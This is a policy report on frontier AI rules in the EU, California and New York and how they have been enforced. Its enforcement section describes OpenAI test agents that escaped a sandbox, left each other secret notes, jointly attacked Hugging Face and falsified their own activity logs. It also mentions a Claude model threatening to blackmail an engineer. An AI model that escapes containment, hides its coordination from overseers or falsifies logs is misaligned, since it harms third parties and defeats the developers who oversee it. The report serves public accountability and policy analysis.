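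### The European compromise and the Code

The EU came closest to dropping its binding rules for foundation models in November 2023, within weeks of the Bletchley summit. That June, the European Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models of any size. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. France, Germany and Italy responded with a joint paper proposing codes of conduct instead, under which developers would publish basic information about their models and initially face no penalties. The three governments argued that the EU should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

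Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December that kept the rules binding but limited most of the safety duties to models with systemic risk. The three governments had wanted a code to replace legal duties, but the deal made it a way to show compliance with them. The deal also dropped Parliament's broad coverage and its explicit requirement to involve independent experts, though the Code of Practice later restored part of that requirement.

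This is the only case where a duty to reduce risk survived a direct attempt to remove it. The governments of the EU's three largest economies made the attempt, so its failure is better evidence of commitment than an unopposed vote would be.

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, was an outline that left many questions open for the companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part. The final version of July 2025 is stronger in that it is much more exact, with deadlines for reporting incidents and minimum periods for testing. But the list of risks that every signatory must assess shrank from six to four. The draft listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The final list leaves out automated AI research and discrimination. Discrimination became one of the examples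 of other risks that a company should look for.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the developers had their own workshops with the Code's drafters while most other participants had far less access. That access gave the developers an advantage, but it doesn't prove that they asked for any particular deletion. If they did shape the list, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the worries of 2023 had faded, because the list kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination, the harm that critics of the 2023 debate wanted governments to put first.

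### The changes by kind of duty

The table compares the strongest version of each measure with the final one. For California, the strongest version is SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 taken together. For New York, the strongest version includes the audit and whistleblower provisions that the legislature seems to have dropped before its vote.

| Kind of duty | Provision | What happened to it |
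|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Not releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Dropped in California and New York |
| Outcome | Being able to shut a model down | Dropped in California |
| Outcome | Reducing systemic risk | Kept in the EU, for the most capable models only |
| Procedural | Independent audits | Dropped in California and New York |
| Procedural | Checking the customers of computing clusters | Dropped in California |
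| Procedural | Following a written safety framework | Kept in California and New York |
| Procedural | Protecting whistleblowers | Kept in California for fewer people; dropped in New York |
| Disclosure | Publishing the framework | Kept in California and New York |
| Disclosure | Reporting incidents | Kept in both states, without most near misses |
| Disclosure | A transparency report for each new model | Added in both states |
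| Disclosure | Summaries of risk from internal use | Added in both states, but confidential |
| Disclosure | Registering and naming owners | Added in New York |

In the two states, the provisions that legislators added all concern information, and no duty about outcomes survived. In California, Wiener deliberately left the ban on unreasonable risk out of SB 53 from the start, because Newsom had already rejected it and the California Report had offered Wiener another approach. The audits are a clearer case of dilution, since the committee agreed to them unanimously in July and they had been removed by September.

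The governors did more than the legislatures to weaken the outcome duties. The California and New York legislatures both voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and each time the governor stopped the ban. These votes are evidence that more than a few advocates wanted strict rules, though legislators can vote for a strict bill more easily when they expect the governor to take the blame for weakening it.

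### How much goes back to 2023

The compute threshold is the clearest link to 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations, and the same number appears in SB 1047, SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act. The committee's staff wrote that SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the California Report. Newsom commissioned that report because he had vetoed SB 1047, whose outline Wiener published in the middle of the 2023 surge. California would probably not have had SB 53, in this form, in 2025 if nobody had been alarmed in 2023.

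The duty to publish a safety framework also grew out of the 2023 surge of concern. Several developers began writing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and 2024. SB 53 cites these commitments among its reasons and turns the voluntary practice into a legal obligation.

Other provisions owe more to later events. The July amendments on capability thresholds followed two company documents from spring 2025, in which Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. The reports on internal use address the California Report's concern that a capable model might deceive its developers before its release. To explain why legislators should worry about loss of control, the committee's staff cited the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023, but also a 2025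 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer. New York's registration scheme came out of the bargaining with Hochul and has no obvious link to 2023.

The idea that the EU AI Act should cover general-purpose models dates from 2022, before the surge. The separate category for the most capable models took shape in the negotiations of late 2023. France, Germany and Italy campaigned against the rules during the same months, so the attention of 2023 brought in opponents of the rules as well as supporters.

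The American provisions closest to the fears of 2023, a ban on unreasonable risk and a requirement to be able to shut a model down, did not become law. The EU AI Act does include their nearest European equivalent, a duty to mitigate systemic risk.

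## What developers have published and changed since the rules arrived

Some developers had been publishing safety frameworks for nearly two years before any law required one, so a law can look effective when companies just keep doing what they already did. Better evidence would be something they now do differently, such as publishing a risk assessment they used to withhold or keeping a promise they would otherwise have dropped.

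### Promises made before the rules

Starting in July 2023, 16 AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, including one to protect model weights from theft. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) cites an earlier study that found less public evidence for this commitment than for any of the others. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about how they kept it. They may have protected the weights well in private, but outsiders could not check.

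In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish a safety framework. Sixteen signed at the summit, and CSIS puts the eventual number at 20. But *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, counts only 12 developers that have published one, so at least eight signatories apparently never did. The practice was still spreading when the laws arrived. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

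California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice, a finding reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules. They added that not all developers reported consistently enough to protect the public. If they were right, the law should have more effect on developers that lagged behind than on the leaders.

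### Who signed the Code

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. At least one small firm, Accexible, disappeared from the Commission's list between April and September without explanation.

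xAI said that it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, and signed only that chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Israeli company AI21 Labs had not signed either when Wan and colleagues checked in 2025.

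Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence of commitment, because companies had selfish reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta, which refused to sign, is still subject to the Act.

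xAI's choice is more interesting. The company accepted the chapter closest to the worries of 2023 and rejected the two that had less to do with them. If the industry had regarded catastrophic risk as a passing fad, one might have expected the reverse. But xAI may simply have thought the safety chapter cheap to follow, and its record of publishing things was poor.

### The Transparency Index

The most careful measurement of what companies publish was made slightly too early to test the rules. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its data sources, risk test results or whistleblower policy. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then contest their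 scores.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder and the group of companies had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, and the researchers had tightened others. But companies also withdrew information. OpenAI, for instance, no longer disclosed who provided its computing power.

Companies that signed the Code, including xAI, averaged 45 points, and those that didn't averaged 34. Wan and colleagues still believed that European policy had so far had "minimal impact" on corporate transparency. The dates support this view, because they scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, and companies prepared their reports in May and June, before the Commission published the Code. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, also helped to write the Code, so he had no obvious motive to play down its effect.

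The gap more likely reflects which companies chose to sign. A company that already documents its models thoroughly can follow the Code with little extra work and may well sign it, while a secretive company stays away. Signatories would then score higher even if signing changed nothing. Five of the eight signatories had also written their own reports, compared with two of the five other companies, and self-written reports scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled.

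The comparison also covers so few companies that a single one can decide the result. Without IBM, a signatory that scored 95, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Leaving out AI21 Labs as well, the only high scorer among the non-signatories, brings it back to about 12.

Many of the indicators concern matters that SB 53 does not cover, such as training data and energy use. The ones on risk are more useful because they give a baseline for measuring the law's effect. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) earned the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results alongside it. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not. If they start publishing the risk summaries that SB 53 requires, the law will have changed their behaviour, and the complaint that it merely codified existing practice will be fair only about the companies that already published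 such results.

Wan and colleagues did find one sign that the Code had affected what a company wrote. Google added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its safety framework, one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to cover.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a promise

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. The accusation followed the company's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the framework. OpenAI disputed the watchdog's claim that it had violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

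OpenAI's framework requires models with high cyber risk to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interprets its framework as requiring these safeguards only for models that combine high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

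The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so in February there was no official finding.

The dispute shows how hard it can be to hold a company to a rule it wrote itself. OpenAI had to publish and justify a change within 30 days if the statement in the safety report changed the framework, but not if it only explained the framework. When a contract is ambiguous, courts often prefer the reading that is worse for whoever drafted it. SB 53 does not require courts to read safety frameworks this way, and without a rule like that, a company can gain from writing unclearly.

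Because of SB 53, however, OpenAI had to claim that it was obeying the law, whereas before 2026 it could have told its critics that the framework was voluntary. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

### How developers rewrite their frameworks

Zhu's study of those changes is the most direct evidence from 2026. For each commitment in an old version of a framework, Zhu looks for a counterpart in the next version and classes the commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed or moved elsewhere. Zhu then checks whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

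Google DeepMind's framework includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to check. Google's announcement described the framework's capability levels as "sharpened".

Across twelve revisions by seven companies, about three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 new commitments. In the eight revisions that came with some public account, companies failed to clearly identify 64 percent of material changes, or 30 percent if changes mentioned only in general terms are counted as identified. They failed to clearly identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

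These figures need some caution. A Claude model did much of the first classification, other runs of Claude models provided the independent checks, and no person besides Zhu, the sole author, classified the changes. The count also gives every commitment the same weight, so a company that drops a major promise and adds three trivial ones appears to have improved. Still, anyone can check the classifications, because the study includes them with quotations from both versions.

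xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The latest, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, and 24 of them weakened or removed a commitment. The attorney general could reasonably ask xAI for the justification that SB 53 requires. Zhu doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, and the study defines a material change to a single commitment, while the statute refers to modifying the framework as a whole.

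### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that pledge and separated what Anthropic promises to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

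SB 53, a disclosure law, did not prevent Anthropic from loosening its unilateral commitments, and legislators had not designed it to. It requires only that developers publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic published the text and, as Zhu notes, explained its reasons at length.

Anthropic explained the big change better than the small ones. Of the 86 material changes that Zhu counts, Anthropic clearly identified 28, mentioned 31 in general terms and left out 27. One change it left out was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons with five other revisions, but not with this one, its largest. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change, which would take little work because a marked-up copy would be enough.

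Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits out of its Responsible Scaling Policy and into a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose section on revisions closely follows the wording of SB 53. Zhu groups such moves with weakenings, which can mislead. If the compliance framework is the document California enforces, the audit commitments may now bind Anthropic more firmly than before. However, Anthropic could then loosen the rest of its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document the state can enforce.

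The rewrite is consistent with the worry that SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, but competition explains it at least as well, and similar changes began before the law. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision, which added harmful manipulation, lets the company consider how much risk its model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Three leading developers' precautions now depend partly on what their competitors do.

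Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it expected competition to erode safety work without a law. Even with the law in place, safety work has eroded, at least in developers' written commitments.

### The missing comparison group

Zhu also compares revisions from before and after 1 January 2026. The share of material changes that companies failed to identify clearly rose from 60 percent to 67 percent, while the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78 percent to 72 percent. These differences are weak evidence about the effect of SB 53, because there were only three revisions before that date and five after it, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind made revisions in both periods. Zhu claims no causal effect.

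| Revision | SB 53 in force? | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | No | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Yes | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | No | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | Yes | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

Although SB 53 applies to both companies, Anthropic's later revision weakened more commitments and explained less, while Google DeepMind's strengthened more commitments than it weakened and explained more. Something other than the law must account for at least part of the difference.

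Even a large and consistent change would be hard to interpret. Suppose the companies that SB 53 covers weakened 20 promises in its first year. If similar companies outside the law also weakened 20, the law probably made no difference. If they weakened 40, the law may have halved the number. Nobody can make this comparison, because SB 53 began to apply to every large frontier developer on the same day. The companies it leaves out are mostly smaller or train less powerful models, so they would probably have behaved differently anyway. A researcher could in principle compare developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, but hardly any companies train frontier models.

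The rules' effects also have no clear starting date. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the first version of Anthropic's compliance framework dates from that December. A comparison that begins in January 2026 counts the framework as something Anthropic did before the law, although Anthropic plainly wrote it because of the law. The European duties had also applied since August 2025, and models were becoming more dangerous. A company that added a safeguard against hacking in 2026 might have been responding to SB 53, the EU AI Act or a model's new ability to hack.

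Matching details are better evidence of the rules' influence than averages are. Google's new risk category matches the Code, and Anthropic's promise to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days closely follows SB 53. Both suggest that the rules changed what companies wrote. Showing that they also changed what companies did would take something like an internal decision to delay a release because the risk assessment was incomplete. Any such evidence is probably mostly in the reports that companies send to the AI Office, which outsiders cannot read.

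## Enforcement so far, and the test of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 outsiders learned a good deal about how OpenAI tests its models, because the models broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was measuring how well they could hack and had switched off the safety filters that normally restrain them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help. Days later, OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

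The attackers were AI agents, which are copies of the models that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions. About 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving each other secret notes, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. They falsified parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test.

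Supporters of frontier AI rules had warned of roughly this kind of event since 2023. SB 53 had been in force for just over six months, so the breach is a fair test of what the law can do.

### Why the breach did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law lists four kinds of incident, and the breach clearly falls outside three of them.

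Under these clauses, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but there are no reports that anyone died or was injured.

Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the breach involved both. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and no account of the breach describes harm near that scale.

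The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring. Agents that falsify their own logs seem to do exactly this. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, which the exclusion does not cover.

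The clause also requires that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that it didn't, because the company had deliberately removed the models' safeguards and the damage was limited. An official could answer that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a company nobody had asked them to target. Snow's reading is defensible, but the text also allows the opposite conclusion.

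A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That would be a good reason not to require a report when a criminal steals an AI company's payroll records, but it is a poor one when the company's own models carry out an attack.

Legislators added the condition about increased risk only in September 2025, to satisfy the bill's opponents. Without it, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the falsified logs, so the amendment probably determined the outcome of the law's first serious test.

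### What a report would have added

In this case, a duty to report might have changed little. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own part in it on 21 July. Even if SB 53's 15-day reporting period had begun on 16 July, OpenAI would have had until 31 July to report. The state would have received a confidential report about a breach already in the news.

Earlier incidents matter more because they could have warned officials. Mission Local writes that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and that Reuters tied the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website the same month. California later alleged that OpenAI's models had also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Officials who had known about such episodes at the time could have asked OpenAI, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, what it was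 doing to contain its agents. A rule that applies only after an injury would not have alerted them in time to do so.

The public account of the breach also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated because OpenAI gave them access. The company limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine the effectiveness of its safeguards or the quality of its response. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures". A legally required auditor could have asked about those failures, though the July 2025 version of SB 53 would not have required audits until 2030.

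At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By then, large developers should have sent the state at least two sets of summaries of the risks from using their models internally, unless they had set themselves a slower schedule. If the chair of a committee that handled the bill couldn't tell whether companies were obeying it, the public probably couldn't either.

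### The same breach under the other rules

| Rules | Would OpenAI have had to report the breach? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | No, according to state officials | Nobody was hurt, and deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Almost certainly | Deception outside a test for deception was always reportable |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Probably not | It copies SB 53's definitions |
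| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Probably | It covered models acting on their own and failures of safety controls, even if nobody was hurt |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, at least for the model already on sale | It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt |

The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Even then, New York's shorter 72-hour deadline won't apply to an event that the definitions leave out. The state's new AI office, DIGIT, could read the clause on deception more broadly than Californian officials did, because the wording permits it. It could also use its rulemaking power to consider new reporting duties, the simplest fix available in either state.

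The breach fits much more easily into the wider reporting rule that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener similarly believes that his bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He said so while running for Congress, but New York's wording derives from his bill, so the breach's fit with that wording supports his claim.

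European rules would probably have required a report. A lawyer might argue that the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches covers only the developer's own systems, not a break-in elsewhere. That argument may not help OpenAI, because California alleges that agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. The AI Act also excludes models used only for research before they go on the market. This exclusion might apply to the unreleased model involved in the attack, but the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

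If the Code applied, OpenAI had five days from learning of its models' involvement to report it to the AI Office. Such reports are confidential, so the public can't check whether it did. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July for failing to report, because its power to fine began on 2 August.

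### California goes to court

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California about the breach, but Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving OpenAI's models.

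On 16 November Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant monitoring. He also alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

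OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta has called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are losses of control the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from trivial to serious. The state learned of them through a subpoena under older powers, and apparently not through SB 53.

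The state's lawyers complain that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with its own blog posts and several dozen partly blacked-out messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

#### Whether the case rests on SB 53

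The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The title page does not cite SB 53, and neither KPBS nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions it among the grounds for the suit.

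SB 53 could still support the state's case. When the state sues over an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, it can rely on a breach of another statute, even one not named on the complaint's title page. Several of Bonta's allegations overlap with conduct SB 53 forbids, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risk or silencing certain employees. But a case built mainly on SB 53 would presumably seek that law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and IBTimes UK reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

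If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. However, a court might count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The trial judge had counted each of the company's misleading communications about its pelvic implants as a separate violation. A very large number of OpenAI's users could have read its assurances about safety.

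The older laws also offer remedies that matter more to a company this size. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's main chapter provides for penalties but not for orders like these. Under nuisance law, the state can also argue that the testing itself was too dangerous, without having to show that OpenAI broke a promise or failed to file a report.

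The suit therefore asks a judge to impose something close to the outcome duty that Newsom vetoed in SB 1047. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe tests could hurt companies, public bodies and internet users more than they benefit society. It is hard to predict whether a court will agree. Most of the harm is still potential, and a judge may hesitate to design security rules for AI laboratories without guidance from the legislature.

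#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state seemed to be singling out one company for a problem "identified by every major AI lab". He said that since the breach OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He added that the company would continue to work "constructively" with the attorney general, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

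He is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their own systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing, but it points to a drawback of enforcing safety through lawsuits. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers may have had failures they did not disclose. If the state sues a company that has published its failures, others may publish less. Requiring every developer to report near misses would avoid this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by keeping quiet.

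By late November no court had ruled on any of the allegations. Bonta repeated in his 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A complaint gives only one side's account, and OpenAI has not yet had to answer it in court.

#### How much the lawsuit says about commitment

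California has a strong financial reason to leave its AI companies alone. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A government with only a passing concern about AI would be unlikely to take the financial risk of suing one of those two companies.

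It is less clear that the concern of 2023 led to Bonta's case. The Unfair Competition Law and the law of nuisance are much older than frontier AI, and he could have brought the same case if SB 53 had never passed. The breach alone may have prompted him to sue. The Associated Press notes that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to children and vulnerable adults, so lawsuits against the company under general law had become fairly normal.

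Other states also reacted to the breach, although SB 53 gives them no powers. In August Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, subpoenaed OpenAI over what he called its "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company. Marshall and Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday are both Republicans. Their involvement is evidence that concern about an AI system escaping its developer's control extends beyond a small elite, though an actual hack of a well-known company is easier to care about than a forecast of one.

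### The first European requests

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first requests for information in August 2026, within four weeks of the Commission gaining the power to fine them. Sources differ on whether the date was 24 or 29 August. Either date is quick for a new regulator and suggests that officials had prepared their questions before the power took effect.

A request's legal form determines how much pressure it puts on a company. The AI Office can begin with an informal dialogue, which carries no threat of a fine. In a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission must explain the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Refusing to answer can also lead to a fine. Neither the dialogue nor the formal request is an accusation of breaking the law, since regulators usually need the answers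 before they know whether they have a case.

The lack of any fine since then is therefore unsurprising. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission sent the social network X a formal request for information in October 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. If the AI Office took as long, its first fine would come in late 2028. Officials could act faster in an emergency, because the Commission's July 2026 regulation lets it keep a dangerous model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission has not publicly used that power, though OpenAI's agents gave it a plausible reason to consider it.

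### New York gets ready

New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until 1 January 2027, so its preparations are the only evidence so far. They are more substantial than California's in one respect, because New York is building an office whose main job is to supervise frontier developers. California gave the reports to an emergency agency and the lawsuits to its attorney general, who also handles many other matters, including gun violence and consumer fraud.

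Large developers have at least a month to register, because DIGIT opened its portal before the end of November. They also contribute to its costs, so the office depends less on legislators remembering to fund it each year, which should help it survive after the public has lost interest. The planned centre at Binghamton University will give it technical advice, and the state's attorney general, who brings the larger cases, has an AI unit.

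But the office is small. Hochul announced its first full-time employee only in September, less than four months before the Act takes effect, and the companies he will supervise employ thousands of specialists. A handful of officials can check whether a company has filed its statement and published a framework, but they will find it much harder to judge whether the framework is good or whether the company follows it. The way DIGIT treats a vague framework in early 2027 will probably be the first sign of what kind of regulator it intends to be.

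### No penalties yet

No company is publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. That means nothing in New York, where the RAISE Act isn't yet in force, and very little in the EU after four months. California's record is more informative, because SB 53 has applied since January and the state has had two obvious occasions to use it.

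The first test was the complaint in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. No public finding or penalty has followed. The attorney general may have judged the case too weak because the disputed rule was ambiguous, or he may still be working on it. The second test was the Hugging Face breach. Officials concluded that the reporting rule did not apply, and the attorney general turned to laws that were not about AI.

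California opened a formal investigation into OpenAI and then took it to court, so its reluctance to use SB 53 doesn't look like indifference. The weakness seems to lie in the statute, which gave the state no report of the breach, no auditor's findings and no power to order safer testing. Bonta could still use SB 53 against OpenAI if the case uncovers a false statement about catastrophic risk or a specific promise that the company broke, though he would probably learn of either from documents he obtained under other laws.

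## Political support, attempts to override the rules, and later additions

When California sued OpenAI, it relied on old laws that nobody is trying to repeal. SB 53 and the RAISE Act face more opposition, because the Trump administration and much of the technology industry have spent well over a year trying to override state AI laws. Few politicians would have a reason to defend these two laws if only a small elite had ever wanted them.

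### How legislators voted

| Measure | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament, March 2024 | 523 | 46 |
| EU AI Act | Council of the EU, May 2024 | All 27 governments | None |
| RAISE Act | New York Senate, June 2025 | 58 | 1 |
| RAISE Act | New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119 | 22 |
| SB 53 | California Senate, final vote, September 2025 | 29 | 8 |

A few well-funded think tanks are unlikely to have produced majorities this large, but enthusiasm for frontier rules was weaker than the majorities suggest. Members of the European Parliament voted on the whole AI Act, most of which deals with other things, such as facial recognition and software that sorts job applicants. The California Senate had passed the early version of SB 53, which was mainly a whistleblower bill, by 37 votes to none, so Wiener probably lost some support because of the safety duties.

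New York's vote is the most informative, because the legislature passed the bill while it still banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* lists labour groups, start-ups, investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the bill's supporters.

### What pollsters asked

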